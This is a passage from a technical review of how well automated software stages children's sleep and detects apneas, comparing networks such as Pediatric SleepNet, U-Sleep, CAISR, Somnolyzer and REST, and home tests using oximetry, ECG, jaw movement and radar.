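| 12 years and over | 2,348 | 991 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

Some figures differ by 0.01 between parts of the paper, so the youngest group's kappa appears as both 0.48 and 0.49. The difference is too small to matter.

A kappa of 0.48 is low in practical terms. *The Boston Children's Hospital sleep corpus* (Tripathi, Ganglberger and colleagues, 2025) describes the 15,695 recordings behind the network and reports how common each stage was at each age. With that mix of stages, a kappa of 0.48 in young infants corresponds to agreement on roughly 60% of epochs, and a kappa of 0.72 in teenagers corresponds to roughly 80%.

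More than half of the improvement with age occurs by the end of the first year. Tripathi and colleagues suggest that the smaller number of infant recordings may have contributed to the low agreement. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because the version for infants aged 6 to 12 months was trained on fewer than half as many recordings as the version for younger infants, yet its kappa was much higher.

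At every age, the network's most common mistake was confusing N1 with N2, most often in infants and less often as age increased. In patients aged 12 and over, the network correctly labeled just over 60% of N1 epochs and more than 80% of epochs in every other stage. Somaskandhan and colleagues' network identified only 18% of N1 epochs, but N1 made up 3% of their recordings, so the network had few examples to learn from and the misses barely affected its overall accuracy.

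The Boston recordings have only one set of human labels, so it is hard to tell whether a kappa of 0.72 matches the agreement between clinicians. That kappa is lower than the 0.78 between the two technologists in Iceland. However, the Boston labels came from ordinary clinical scoring, and Kevat and colleagues' tests of U-Sleep suggest that a program agrees less with such labels than with the majority view of experts.

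About 10 to 12 technologists produced the Boston labels between 2010 and 2024, using whichever edition of the AASM rules was current. The files do not record who scored which night. Researchers therefore cannot use these labels to measure how much the technologists differed from one another, or how close the network came to the best agreement possible.

### Why the youngest infants are difficult

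Merging the non-REM stages raised kappa by 0.18 in infants under six months but by only 0.06 in the oldest group, so much of the disagreement in young infants was about which non-REM stage they were in.

In the first two months after term, non-REM sleep usually can't be divided into stages, which is why the AASM's infant rules have a single non-REM label. The Boston files nevertheless use the five standard labels at every age. Tripathi and colleagues trained and tested on those labels without converting them to the infant rules.

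Oddly, recordings in the collection from infants under six months average 211 epochs labeled N4 and only 39 labeled N3. N4 is an old name for the deepest sleep, which the AASM merged into N3 in 2007. In infants aged 6 to 12 months, the averages are 16 for N4 and 268 for N3. Technologists may have used the spare N4 label when they couldn't divide a young infant's non-REM sleep into stages.

In their paper on the collection, Tripathi and colleagues merged N4 into N3 to study trends with age. If the team prepared the network's training data the same way, the network learned to label much of young infants' undivided non-REM sleep as deep sleep. Some of its disagreement with clinicians in five-stage scoring would then come from inconsistent labels rather than misreading the EEG.

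The network's nine signals also include neither video nor breathing, both of which technologists rely on in young infants.

Prematurity is another problem because the researchers grouped infants by age since birth, while the scoring rules count age from term. A seven-month-old born three months early would be scored by the version for infants aged 6 to 12 months, although the baby's brain development is closer to that of a four-month-old.

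Using three stages avoids the need to divide non-REM sleep, but the youngest infants are still hard to stage. The network correctly labeled only about 75% of their wake epochs and often labeled the rest as non-REM sleep. This error also lowers the AHI.

Ahmed, Taytard and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in sleep diagnostics for children under 2 years of age*, reviewed the evidence up to April 2025 and found no AI tool validated for independent diagnostic use in this age group. They note that human scoring also varies substantially, because infants wake often to feed and their EEG changes quickly over the first two years. Pediatric SleepNet, which came after their search, is a clear advance for infants in three-stage scoring, but its five-stage labels for infants under six months are too unreliable for clinicians to use without rescoring.

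### What happens when software learns from adults

Tripathi and colleagues ran two existing programs, U-Sleep and CAISR, on the same test recordings. CAISR also marks arousals, breathing events and limb movements. Nasiri, Ganglberger and colleagues had developed it on adult recordings and listed the lack of children as a limitation in *CAISR* (2025).

| Age | Pediatric SleepNet | U-Sleep | CAISR |
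|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 6–12 months | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 2–3 years | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 10–11 years | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Over 18 years | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| All test recordings | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Good results in adults did not carry over to young children. On 100 recordings from Stanford's sleep laboratory, of people aged 43 on average, Nasiri and colleagues found kappas of 0.77 to 0.80 between CAISR and three experts. U-Sleep's were slightly lower, at 0.74 to 0.75. In Boston, CAISR's kappa fell to 0.34 in the youngest infants, and U-Sleep did better than CAISR overall. Somaskandhan and colleagues point out that U-Sleep's developers had used two public collections of children's recordings, which may be one reason it did better, although the Boston paper describes both programs' training data as adult.

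Pediatric SleepNet had one advantage in this comparison: it was the only program trained on Boston recordings, so it could learn the local equipment and scoring habits as well as the features of children's sleep. This advantage seems small in patients over 18, since the three programs were within 0.03 of one another in that group. It may be larger in infants, whose labels depend more on local convention. Deliberate bias against CAISR is unlikely, because many of the same researchers developed it.

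Baumert and colleagues had already isolated the effect of the training subjects' age more directly in 2023, by keeping the network design the same and changing only the recordings used to train it. In children aged 4.5 to 10, accuracy was 88.9% after training on children and 78.9% after training on adults. A second network design showed a similar drop.

The adult-trained network identified 95% of REM epochs but only 71% of wake and 22% of N1. It also labeled many other epochs as REM. The next table shows how these mistakes changed the measures in a child's report. Each cell gives the median error, followed by the range for the middle half of the children. Negative numbers mean the network's value was too low.

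| Measure | Trained on children | Trained on adults | Trained on all ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sleep time | 0% (−1 to 1) | 2% (1 to 5) | 0% (−1 to 1) |
| Total time awake | 0% (−4 to 3) | −20% (−40 to −8) | −1% (−5 to 3) |
| Time awake after first falling asleep | 0% (−11 to 11) | −33% (−55 to −13) | −1% (−13 to 10) |
| Share of REM sleep | 3% (−5 to 13) | 35% (15 to 67) | 3% (−5 to 13) |
| Delay before REM sleep | 0% (−18 to 0) | −72% (−92 to −4) | 0% (−21 to 0) |

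If a child spends 18% of sleep in REM, a 35% overestimate raises the reported share to about 24%. For a quarter of the children, the adult-trained network overestimated REM sleep by more than 67%. It also typically placed the first REM sleep far too early, which matters because clinicians use early REM sleep as a sign of narcolepsy. Its estimate of total sleep time was much more accurate, so its staging errors would usually have had little effect on the number of breathing events per hour of sleep.

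Training on a mixture of children, adults and older adults nearly closed the gap, with an accuracy of 87.5% in children, but large errors remained on individual nights. Of the staging errors that all versions made, 55% fell within four epochs of a change of stage, where human scorers often disagree too.

Age probably does not explain the whole 10-point drop. Nearly all the children (1,214 of 1,232) came from the CHAT trial, while the adults came from other studies with different equipment and scorers. Models trained only on adults therefore had no CHAT recordings in their training data.

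The same problem affects the comparison with older adults. A network trained on younger adults reached 88.1% on people aged 75 and over, compared with 88.4% for one trained on that age group. But most of the older adults came from studies that also supplied younger adults, so the first network had already been trained on recordings that shared those studies' equipment and scoring.

Baumert and colleagues prefer one network trained on a wide range of ages over separate networks for each age group. Tripathi and colleagues report that their infant versions did better than a single pediatric network, but give no figures for that comparison. The two positions are compatible, because Baumert and colleagues studied no infants or toddlers and wrote that very young children might need their own systems, while Tripathi and colleagues used one version for everyone over the age of one.

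### Children with epilepsy and other diagnoses

Pediatric SleepNet had an overall kappa of 0.68 in both boys and girls. Its performance varied more by diagnosis than by sex. Tripathi and colleagues compared patients who had one of seven conditions with patients in the same age group who did not.

Epilepsy had the most consistent effect. Kappa was lower in patients with epilepsy in all nine age groups, significantly so in eight. At 6 to 12 months, it was 0.56 with epilepsy and 0.65 without. At 12 years and over, it was 0.64 with epilepsy and 0.73 without, and agreement in teenagers with epilepsy was about as low as in toddlers generally.

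Epilepsy can produce abnormal bursts and slow waves in the EEG even between seizures that can hide or resemble the patterns that define sleep stages. Technologists can misread them too, so some of the extra disagreement may come from the reference scoring. The researchers wrote that the gaps between children with and without a diagnosis tended to narrow with age, but the gap for epilepsy was larger at age 12 and over (0.09) than under six months (0.05).

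The evidence for the other conditions is weaker. Among children aged 3 to 4, kappa was 0.44 in those with hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, and 0.70 in those without it. This is the largest gap reported in the paper's text, but few children had the condition and the result was barely significant (p = 0.04). At age 1 to 2, the gap was 0.07 and not significant. Agreement was also generally lower in children with Down syndrome, autism and related conditions, or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), especially at younger ages.

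Seven conditions in nine age groups make 63 comparisons. If none of the conditions affected staging, about three comparisons would still be significant at the usual 5% threshold by chance. The team did not report correcting for this. A simple correction divides 0.05 by 63, which gives a threshold of about 0.0008. Of the p-values stated for individual comparisons, only the one for epilepsy at age 12 and over (0.0003) is below it. This correction is strict, and the effect for epilepsy was in the same direction in every age group, which is good evidence that epilepsy affects staging. The isolated results for other conditions lack that support.

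Some of those results are hard to explain as effects of the condition. Under six months, agreement was significantly worse in infants with autism and related conditions than in other infants (0.41 against 0.49), but at 6 to 12 months it was significantly better (0.67 against 0.63). Asthma was associated with lower agreement under six months, although it does not directly alter the EEG. Chance can produce results like these when researchers test many small groups.

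The paper also reports a kappa of 0.36 for infants under six months with ADHD or a related disorder, but clinicians do not diagnose ADHD at that age. Tripathi and colleagues wrote in the earlier paper that clinicians had assigned the diagnostic codes before the sleep study. But the collection began in 2010, and 42% of the recordings from infants under six months carry a code for possible contact with COVID-19. The files probably include codes from later visits, so infants in the ADHD group may have received that diagnosis years after the study.

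The seven conditions did not include sleep apnea, the most common reason for these studies. Phan and colleagues examined it in the CHAT recordings and found that kappa tended to fall as apnea became more severe. They attribute this to more fragmented sleep. The Icelandic network did about equally well in children with and without apnea, but nearly all of its apnea cases were mild.

### Recordings from outside Boston

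Tripathi and colleagues also tested Pediatric SleepNet on recordings from CHAT and from PATS, a similar US trial in children who snored but had few breathing events. The average kappa was 0.76 in CHAT and 0.69 in PATS. Boston children of similar ages had kappas of about 0.68 to 0.72, so the network did at least as well in the trials as in Boston. CHAT enrolled children from age 5 and PATS from age 3, so neither trial tested the network on infants, for whom it was weakest.

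Kappa may be higher in CHAT partly because a single reading center scored all the recordings, which probably made the labels more consistent. Phan and colleagues' networks reached a kappa of 0.85 on CHAT after training on recordings from that trial, using only one EEG channel and one eye channel. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the studies used somewhat different recordings and may have averaged kappa differently. Still, the gap suggests that learning a reading center's scoring habits can improve agreement more than adding sensors does.

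In both trials, the network also mislabeled N2 as N3 at a higher rate than it missed N3. It labeled 19% of N2 epochs in CHAT and 27% in PATS as N3, while it correctly identified 94% and 96% of N3 epochs. In a typical CHAT child, N2 makes up about 42% of sleep and N3, or deep sleep, about 32%. These error rates alone would raise the reported share of deep sleep from 32% to about 38%. The Boston technologists may have had a lower threshold for scoring N3 than the trials' scorers, and the network would have learned that threshold.

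Fine-tuning on a laboratory's own recordings can reduce this kind of mismatch. Nasiri and colleagues adapted CAISR to an adult laboratory using only 49 recordings at a time, which improved its performance by 2 to 5%. They also questioned whether matching one laboratory's scoring is always desirable, since the program then copies that laboratory's mistakes as well as its conventions.

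## How well does software detect and classify breathing events in children?

Sleep staging gives the hours of sleep used to calculate the AHI. Counting breathing events is a separate task that requires software to combine airflow, breathing effort, blood oxygen and the EEG. In the main pediatric test of a commercial product, the software's totals agreed with three experts' totals about as well as the experts' agreed with one another. There is much less evidence on whether software marks the right events in children or can tell obstructive events from central ones.

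### From signals to an index

A program that follows the AASM rules first sets aside unusable signal, usually caused by the child moving or a sensor coming loose. Somnolyzer, which Boira and colleagues tested, reduces these artifacts where it can, marks the rest and selects which channels to use.

The program then compares the size of each breath with that of the breaths just before it, and marks any drop that is deep and long enough as a possible apnea or hypopnea. If the child has already been breathing shallowly for several minutes and the program uses those breaths as the baseline, a further drop will look smaller than it is.

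For a hypopnea or a short central apnea, the program also has to find an arousal or an oxygen drop. The oxygen drop appears late, because blood takes time to travel from the lungs to the finger or toe and the oximeter averages its readings over several seconds. The program therefore has to search the oxygen signal after the airflow has fallen. A search that is too short misses the drop, and one that is too long may pick up the drop from the next event.

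Software could not identify apneas and hypopneas by counting oxygen drops alone. In 3,984 sleep studies from Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio, staff marked about 215,000 oxygen drops but only 82,000 apneas and hypopneas (Fayyaz, Strang and Beheshti, 2023, *Bringing At-home Pediatric Sleep Apnea Testing Closer to Reality*).

Next, the program uses the chest and abdominal belts to classify each event as obstructive or central. Hypopneas are harder to classify than apneas because the child never stops trying to breathe. The laboratory described in *Differences in Sleep Spindle Characteristics Between Children With Narcolepsy* scores a hypopnea as obstructive if the child works harder to breathe, and as central if effort is reduced for the whole event. A program has to judge these changes in effort from belts that measure effort only indirectly.

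Finally, the program divides the number of events by the hours of sleep to get an index. Errors from every earlier step affect this index. For example, if the program discards an hour of bad signal but still divides by all eight hours of sleep, the index will be about an eighth too low.

Many research programs skip most of these steps. They cut the night's recording into short windows and use a neural network to label each window as containing an event or not. These programs are simpler to build, but their labels are hard to turn into an index.

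### A commercial scorer against three experts

Boira and colleagues ran Philips Respironics' Somnolyzer 4.0 on the sleep studies of 75 children aged 3 to 15 who had come to one hospital in Alicante, Spain, with suspected OSA. Three lung specialists trained in sleep medicine scored every study by hand, without seeing one another's scoring or the software's.

The software's total number of events per hour had an average correlation of 0.92 with the experts' totals, compared with 0.93 between experts. The software averaged 9.9 events per hour, and the experts averaged 9.5 to 9.7. The table gives the intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs), with the range across pairs of scorers.

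| Events per hour | Between experts | Software and experts |
|---|---|---|
| All breathing events | 0.93–0.98 | 0.91–0.99 |
| Obstructive apneas | 0.60–0.86 | 0.67–0.86 |
| Central apneas | 0.75–0.98 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Hypopneas | 0.27–0.75 | 0.36–0.68 |
| Oxygen drops | 0.94–1.00 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Arousals | 0.68–0.94 | 0.69–0.92 |

By this measure, Somnolyzer was about as good as another expert from the same clinic. It was also no better than the experts at counting hypopneas, which were the most common event. The scorers counted an average of 40 to 50 hypopneas per child, while the median number of obstructive apneas was 9 to 16.

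Oxygen drops were much easier to detect because a program only has to check whether the oximeter reading fell by 3 points. *Agreement between automated and manual scoring*, a study of 1,026 home recordings, found the same pattern in patients who had far more events than most children. Software and human scorers counted similar numbers of oxygen drops (29.7 and 28.5 per hour), but the software found only 12.4 hypopneas per hour, while the human scorers found 17.8.

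The software could make sizable errors in individual children even though its total correlates highly with the expert's. The totals varied widely between children, with a standard deviation of 6 to 7 events per hour. With a correlation of 0.92, the differences between software and expert would have a standard deviation of about 2.7, and the limits of agreement would be roughly ±5 events per hour. If an expert counts 6 events per hour, the software could plausibly report anything from 1 to 11. The same calculation gives limits of about ±5 between two experts.

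The paper reports that differences between the software and the experts affected the diagnosis in only two children, and that three children moved between the mild and moderate grades. Errors of up to 5 events per hour would normally change the classification of more children than that, and the paper does not explain how the team counted the affected children.

Boira and colleagues also found no significant difference between the software's average counts and the experts', but this is weak evidence of agreement. The difference between two experts' medians, 1.3 and 2.7 obstructive apneas per hour, was not significant either, so a similar error by the software could also go undetected.

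Only seven of the 75 children did not have OSA by the team's criteria, so the study also provides little evidence about how often the software would wrongly diagnose a healthy child. Even if it had correctly cleared all seven, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity would run from 59 to 100%. The high share of severe cases (40%) also widened the range of totals, which tends to raise both the correlation and the ICC.

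The team excluded children whose main diagnosis was another sleep disorder, such as narcolepsy, insomnia or restless legs syndrome. It also accepted only high-quality recordings of at least 6.5 hours, so loose sensors were less common than on ordinary nights. Agreement on breathing events held up in each age group, but with 75 children split into three groups, each group was small. All three experts worked in the same clinic, and Boira and colleagues recommend repeating the study at several centers.

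The most important gap is that the study compared hourly totals and never matched individual events. *Expert-level probabilistic breathing event detector informs phenotyping of sleep apnea* (Kjaer, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) shows that totals can correlate closely even when many individual events don't match. The team trained a neural network on 5,456 sleep studies and tested it on 1,099 others from six groups of patients. The correlation between its AHI and the experts' was also about 0.92, but its F1 score for individual events was 0.71 for obstructive apneas and as low as 0.51 for another type of event. Somnolyzer may detect individual events in children better or worse than this network did, and its correlation of 0.92 is not enough to tell which.

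### Labeling the night in short windows

In 2023, Fayyaz and colleagues presented a window-based system for children built on a transformer, a type of neural network that learns which parts of its input to process together. They trained and tested it on recordings from Nationwide Children's Hospital and the CHAT trial, cut into 30-second epochs. An epoch counted as positive if apneas or hypopneas covered enough of it, and the system did not distinguish between event types.

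The F1 score was about 83% in both collections. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was about 90%, meaning that the network scored a random epoch with an event higher than a random epoch without one about 90% of the time. The AUROC was lower in younger children but stayed above 80% at every age. These results were good for the time and better than those of four networks designed for adults on the same recordings.

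Fayyaz and colleagues also suggest that the system surpassed human performance, but they did not test human scorers on the same data. The test was easier than scoring a real night, because they removed the epochs in which the child was awake and balanced the data so that epochs with and without events were about equally common. In an ordinary recording, epochs without events are far more common.

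In *Artificial intelligence based platform for the automatic and simultaneous explainable detection* (2025), D'Orazio and colleagues describe REST, a system they built from recordings of 86 children (median age 7.5) at the Bambino Gesù children's hospital in Rome. The recordings included airflow, chest and abdominal movement, heart rate and blood oxygen, but no EEG. The team cut them into 25.6-second windows, and medical staff labeled each window for apnea, oxygen drop and artifact.

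REST has one network for apnea and another for oxygen drops. The apnea network receives airflow, heart rate and the signals from both belts, while the oxygen network receives only the oximeter signal. A third part combines the features extracted by the two networks to detect artifacts. Because each network receives only the signals relevant to its task, it has fewer misleading patterns to learn from a small set of patients.

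Recordings from half the children were used for training and tuning, and those from the other half for testing. REST's balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivity and specificity, was 92.5% for apnea, 98.3% for oxygen drops and 97.6% for artifacts. A standard network that received all the signals together scored 83.1% for apnea and 77.7% for oxygen drops. Separating the signals seems to have helped a lot, at least with so few patients.

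However, this separation means that REST's apnea network receives neither the EEG nor the oximeter signal, so it cannot detect the arousal or oxygen drop required to score a short central apnea. Combining the two networks' outputs could help, but the oxygen drop may occur in the window after the apnea.

REST is also untested on many of the events counted in an AHI. D'Orazio and colleagues grouped obstructive, central and mixed apneas into one class because they had too few central and mixed apneas to train on separately. They do not say whether the staff labeled hypopneas, the most common event in the Alicante study.

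The paper defines REST's "apnea-hypopnea index" as the share of each window that apnea takes up, whereas clinicians use the number of apneas and hypopneas per hour of sleep. Suppose two children each sleep for eight hours, and one has twenty 8-second apneas while the other has ten 16-second apneas. Both spend 160 seconds in apnea, so the share of the night is the same, but the first child has 2.5 apneas per hour and the second has 1.25. REST also doesn't use an EEG, so it can't directly measure how long a child slept.

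Counting the positive windows would not give the usual index either, because an apnea that crosses the boundary between two windows would count twice. Two 5-second apneas in the same window, which are quite possible in a young child, would count once.

### Why rare events produce many false alarms

A program with a balanced accuracy of 92.5% would produce mostly false alarms in a typical child. An eight-hour night has 1,125 windows of 25.6 seconds. Suppose 20 of them contain an apnea, and the program has a sensitivity and a specificity of 92.5% each. It would find 18 or 19 of the 20. It would also wrongly mark 7.5% of the other 1,105 windows, or about 83, so fewer than one in five of its alarms would be real.

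Twenty is a realistic number, since the counts that Fayyaz and colleagues list for Nationwide Children's Hospital average about 21 apneas and hypopneas per recording.

The example assumes equal sensitivity and specificity for simplicity. REST's published sensitivity for apnea is 88%, so a balanced accuracy of 92.5% implies a specificity of about 97%. The table shows the same night under three assumptions. The last column counts each marked window as one event and assumes the child slept for all eight hours. The true rate would be 2.5 events per hour.

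| Sensitivity and specificity | True windows found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Apparent events per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92.5% and 92.5% | 18.5 | 83 | 18% | 12.7 |
| 88% and 97% | 17.6 | 33 | 35% | 6.3 |
| 92.5% and 99.5% | 18.5 | 5.5 | 77% | 3.0 |

The first program would change a mild result to severe, and the second, with REST's own figures, would change it to moderate. Specificity matters far more than sensitivity here because so many windows contain no apnea, and even 97% specificity is too low.

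D'Orazio and colleagues nevertheless report that 89% of REST's apnea alarms were real. Both figures can be right if apneas were much more common in their test. The published results imply that about 22% of the test windows contained an apnea and more than 40% contained an oxygen drop. At that rate, an eight-hour night would have nearly 250 windows with an apnea. Either these children were unusually ill or the windows were not a typical sample of the night. Either way, the 89% would not apply to most children who have a sleep study.

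The same problem affects the 2023 system. In a balanced test, a program with a sensitivity and a specificity of 83% would get an F1 score of 83%. On a night of 960 epochs with 20 positive ones, it would find about 17 of them and raise 160 false alarms. The AUROC does not reflect this problem, because it does not depend on how common the events are.

In *Global Time-Aware Conditioning (GTC)*, Pandey and Lee (2026) tested three general-purpose sleep networks on children's recordings, keeping the natural mix of epochs. At Nationwide Children's Hospital, 0.8% of epochs contained an apnea and 1.9% a hypopnea. In CHAT, whose participants had OSA, the figures were 2.4% and 3.9%. One network labeled 97.9% of the hospital's epochs correctly for apnea, but its F1 score was only 14.6%.

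Pandey and Lee were testing whether telling a network the time of night improves what it learns, so they added only a very simple classifier to each network. A program built to detect apneas should do considerably better than these. But their results show why developers need to test on whole, unselected nights and report how many of the alarms are real.

### Displaced sensors and shallow events

Many false alarms come from sensors that shift when children roll over, rub their noses or pull at the tubes. D'Orazio and colleagues describe artifacts from detached or badly placed sensors as one of the main obstacles to automated scoring in children.

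Each sensor causes a different mistake when it slips. If the tube comes away from the nostrils, the airflow signal goes flat while the belts keep moving, as in an obstructive apnea. The thermal sensor can reveal the error if it is still in place, but whatever pulls the tube loose often dislodges both. A loose belt may stop registering effort, so an obstructive apnea looks central. A disturbed oximeter can show a false oxygen drop, which may cause a harmless dip in airflow to be scored as a hypopnea.

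A technologist can usually recognize these problems from the other signals or the video. Software needs a similar check, and REST's artifact detector is a sensible attempt. It learned from windows that the hospital's staff had marked as spoiled, so it does not depend on a fixed list of faults. However, the paper does not report REST's accuracy for apnea separately in windows with and without artifacts, so it is unclear how often a displaced tube still produces a false apnea.

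A program that discards every stretch that contains movement may also delete real breathing events, because these often end with an arousal and a movement.

Barroso-García, Vaquerizo-Villar and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Deep-Learning Approach to Detect Pediatric Sleep Apnea From Single-Channel Airflow*, left artifacts in their training data, hoping that the network would learn to ignore them, but it did not always do so. In one 10-minute stretch with no breathing events, the network estimated eight. Specialists had marked artifacts at two points in that stretch, which also contained several oxygen drops unrelated to any event. The team suspected that the network had misclassified the changes in airflow as apneas.

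The network also undercounted events. In another 10-minute stretch, specialists had marked 2 apneas and 16 hypopneas, but the network estimated 0.6 events because airflow had fallen only gradually or slightly. The team examined which parts of the signal influenced the network and found that it responded mostly to abrupt changes at the start and end of events. This would explain both errors, since sudden movements change the signal abruptly and mild hypopneas do not. Two examples are too few to show how common such errors are, but human scorers also disagree most about hypopneas.

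Artifacts are worse in infants. Ahmed and colleagues note that the nasal tube often moves in children under 2, and that their small breaths produce weak airflow signals even when the tube stays in place. Exhaled carbon dioxide is a poor backup in newborns because they breathe out too little air at a time for a stable reading.

### Telling central from obstructive events

Obstructive and central apneas have different causes and treatments, as Saha, Montazeri and Yadollahi (2025) point out in *Separating obstructive and central respiratory events during sleep using breathing sounds*. In children, software that labels central apneas as obstructive also raises the OAHI, and possibly the OSA severity grade.

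A program needs good signals for both airflow and effort to tell central apneas from obstructive ones. Many monitors for premature babies have no airflow signal and detect breathing only from chest movement, through the electrodes that record the heartbeat. *How could artificial intelligence aid clinicians caring for preterm neonates*, a 2026 review, explains that these monitors can detect central apneas, because the chest stops moving, but can miss obstructive apneas, because the chest keeps moving.

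Software has few central apneas to learn from. They made up about 8% of the respiratory events in the recordings from Nationwide Children's Hospital, and mixed apneas made up about 3%. Because of this scarcity, REST has a single class for all apneas. D'Orazio and colleagues leave physicians to distinguish the types of apnea for now and plan to automate this later.

Two studies of children did report separate results for central apneas. Somnolyzer's ICC with the Alicante experts was 0.72 to 0.89 for central apneas per hour. *Deep Learning-based Automated Diagnosis of Obstructive Sleep Apnea and Sleep Stage Classification* (2024) tested a radar device that tracks chest and abdominal movement in 281 children. The device's ICC with PSG was 0.76, and its average difference from PSG was 0.15 central apneas per hour.

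Both results are encouraging but hard to interpret. The scorers in Alicante found a median of only one or two central apneas per night, so software can get close to the right number by marking hardly any. Neither result shows whether the software and the human scorers labeled the same events as central.

Studies that do not focus on children have tested classification more directly, and they suggest that it is harder than detection. In *Sleep Apnea Events Recognition Based on Polysomnographic Recordings*, a program for adults was 87.2% accurate at detecting events but only 62.9% accurate at telling types of apnea apart. *Sleep Apnea Detection on a Wireless Multimodal Wearable Device Without Oxygen Flow* (2025) reports that, among the events a program detected, it correctly labeled 95% of the obstructive events and hypopneas but only 77% of the central apneas.

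There is still too little event-by-event evidence to tell whether software performs better or worse in children than in adults. It could perform worse because children's central apneas are rarer and can be shorter, or better if developers trained it on enough pediatric recordings.

A program trained on older patients could misclassify an infant's breathing even with perfect signals. Ahmed and colleagues explain that a healthy infant's chest and abdomen often move in opposite directions, which would suggest an obstruction in an older child. Healthy infants also have many central pauses, especially in the first few months, and software could mistake these for disease. Some small studies have used machine learning to detect apneas in premature babies, including one that identified central apneas specifically. But Ahmed and colleagues found no independent validation of these systems, and they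 list the ability to distinguish normal pauses from disease among the open questions.

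## Can apnea be detected in children with fewer sensors?

Full PSG requires a specialized laboratory, overnight staff and a child who can sleep with sensors on the head, chest, legs and finger. Many families face long waits or long, costly journeys, according to the Canadian Thoracic Society's *Obstructive Sleep Apnea Diagnosis Guideline in children* (2026). Simpler tests, often done at home, record only a few signals, and software estimates the AHI or OAHI from those signals. These tests identify most children with moderate or severe OSA but are much worse at separating mild OSA from normal breathing.

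Many children never have PSG. Tan and Kaditis (2023), in *PRO: home sleep studies in children*, cite a study of 27,837 children under 10 who had their tonsils and adenoids removed for OSA. Only 12.8% had undergone PSG in the 18 months before surgery, and those who lived nearer a sleep center were more likely to have had it. According to Tan and Kaditis, a home test in the US costs $200 to $450, while insurers pay $650 to $1,250 for PSG. They also note that some children don't tolerate the sensors, and some sleep poorly in a laboratory.

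### What each signal shows

An oximeter measures blood oxygen, and software can count the drops per hour. The oximeter does not measure airflow or breathing effort, so it can't distinguish obstructive from central events. It also misses any event that ends in an arousal before oxygen has fallen by 3 percentage points. In the largest test of this approach, which HealthDay (2017) reported, Roberto Hornero and colleagues developed a neural network on oximetry recordings from 589 children and tested it on recordings from 3,602 others. All the children came from 13 pediatric sleep laboratories around the world.

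Adding an airflow sensor lets software detect the breathing event itself as well as its effect on oxygen. In *An explainable deep-learning architecture for pediatric sleep apnea identification*, Jiménez-García, García and colleagues (2023) trained a network to estimate the number of apneas and hypopneas in each 30-minute stretch of airflow and oxygen signals. Their airflow signal came from a thermal sensor, which is better suited to detecting apneas than hypopneas.

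The electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heartbeat, which often slows during an obstruction and speeds up when breathing resumes. García-Vicente, Gutiérrez-Tobal and colleagues estimated the number of breathing events from this signal alone in *ECG-based convolutional neural network in pediatric obstructive sleep apnea diagnosis* (2023). Movement and changes in sleep stage also alter the heart rate, so the ECG gives only indirect evidence of a breathing event.

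The light sensor in an oximeter also records the pulse wave, the small surge of blood into the finger with each heartbeat. Software can use the timing and strength of these surges to estimate sleep and detect arousals. The SleepImage ring combines the pulse wave with blood oxygen. Ingolfsdottir and colleagues used it in Akureyri, and US regulators have cleared it for use from the age of 2. The ring detects arousals as changes in the nervous system's control of the heart and blood vessels. These changes can occur without an arousal on the EEG, so the ring may count more hypopneas than PSG.

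A less obvious signal is jaw movement. When the airway narrows, the child works harder to breathe and the jaw moves more with each breath. An arousal then closes the mouth abruptly. Martinot, Cuthbert and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical validation of a mandibular movement signal based system*, tested Sunrise, a coin-sized sensor worn on the chin. It can detect events that end in an arousal but don't lower oxygen. However, its index also counts periods of increased effort that end in an arousal but don't meet the definition of an apnea or hypopnea. The OAHI excludes these periods.

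Radar can track the movement of the chest and abdomen without touching the child. The QSA600, the device tested in *Deep Learning-based Automated Diagnosis of Obstructive Sleep Apnea and Sleep Stage Classification*, combines radar with a fingertip oximeter. Because it detects breathing effort, it can also identify central events. But it has no airflow sensor, and a parent in the room can interfere with the radar signal.

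### How accurate are these tests?

The table shows how well five tests identified children at or above three cut-offs on PSG. Each cell gives sensitivity and specificity, with the AUROC in parentheses where the study reported it. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated per child, not per event.

| Test | Test group | 1 event per hour | 5 events per hour | 10 events per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
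| Oximetry network (HealthDay) | 3,602 children | (0.79) | (0.85) | (0.91) |
| Wrist oximeter (Ohn and colleagues) | 76 children | 76%, 61% (0.71) | 79%, 76% (0.86) | Not reported |
| ECG (García-Vicente and colleagues) | 299 recordings | 84%, 46% | 77%, 91% | 54%, 98% |
| Jaw movement (Martinot and colleagues) | 140 children | 83%, 53% (0.75) | 90%, 80% (0.90) | 100%, 88% (0.95) |
| Radar and oximeter (QSA600) | 281 children | 82%, 91% (0.92) | 84%, 95% (0.96) | 90%, 97% (0.99) |

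In *Performance Accuracy of Wrist-Worn Oximetry and Its Automated Output Parameters*, Ohn, Maddison and colleagues (2023) tested a wrist oximeter on children in Perth, Australia, two to four weeks before surgery to remove their tonsils and adenoids. Software counted oxygen drops of at least 3 percentage points. A count of 5 or more per hour identified 11 of the 14 children with moderate or severe OSA, but also flagged 15 of the other 62.

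Ohn and colleagues compared this count with the McGill oximetry score, which a physician assigns by looking for clusters of oxygen drops and judging how deep they are. The automated count was more sensitive, but it is unclear by how much, because the paper reports the McGill score's sensitivity as 33.0% in the abstract and 66.7% in the results. The physician could not score ten recordings because of artifacts, while the software could still produce a count.

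The radar device has the best figures in the table, but they need confirmation. The team used four-fold cross-validation. They split the 281 children into four groups and tested the software on each group after training it on the other three. The software was therefore never tested on a child whose recording it had trained on, but all the children came from one hospital in Beijing over three months. Two of the eight authors work for the manufacturer. The limits of agreement for the OAHI were also wide, at about ±11 events per hour, although severe cases may account for much of this.

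Ohn et al. and Martinot et al. chose their cut-offs using the same children on whom they reported the results, which tends to make a test look better than it would in new patients. Only 20 children in the jaw-movement study had moderate or severe OSA. However, the manufacturer had trained that study's software on adults, so the algorithm itself had not been fitted to these children.

Jiménez-García and colleagues' network assigned the correct severity grade to 74.5% of the CHAT test recordings but only 62.3% of those from the University of Chicago, even though the team had used other Chicago recordings to tune it. It was still more than 84% accurate at judging whether a recording fell above or below each severity cut-off.

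### Why mild OSA is harder to detect

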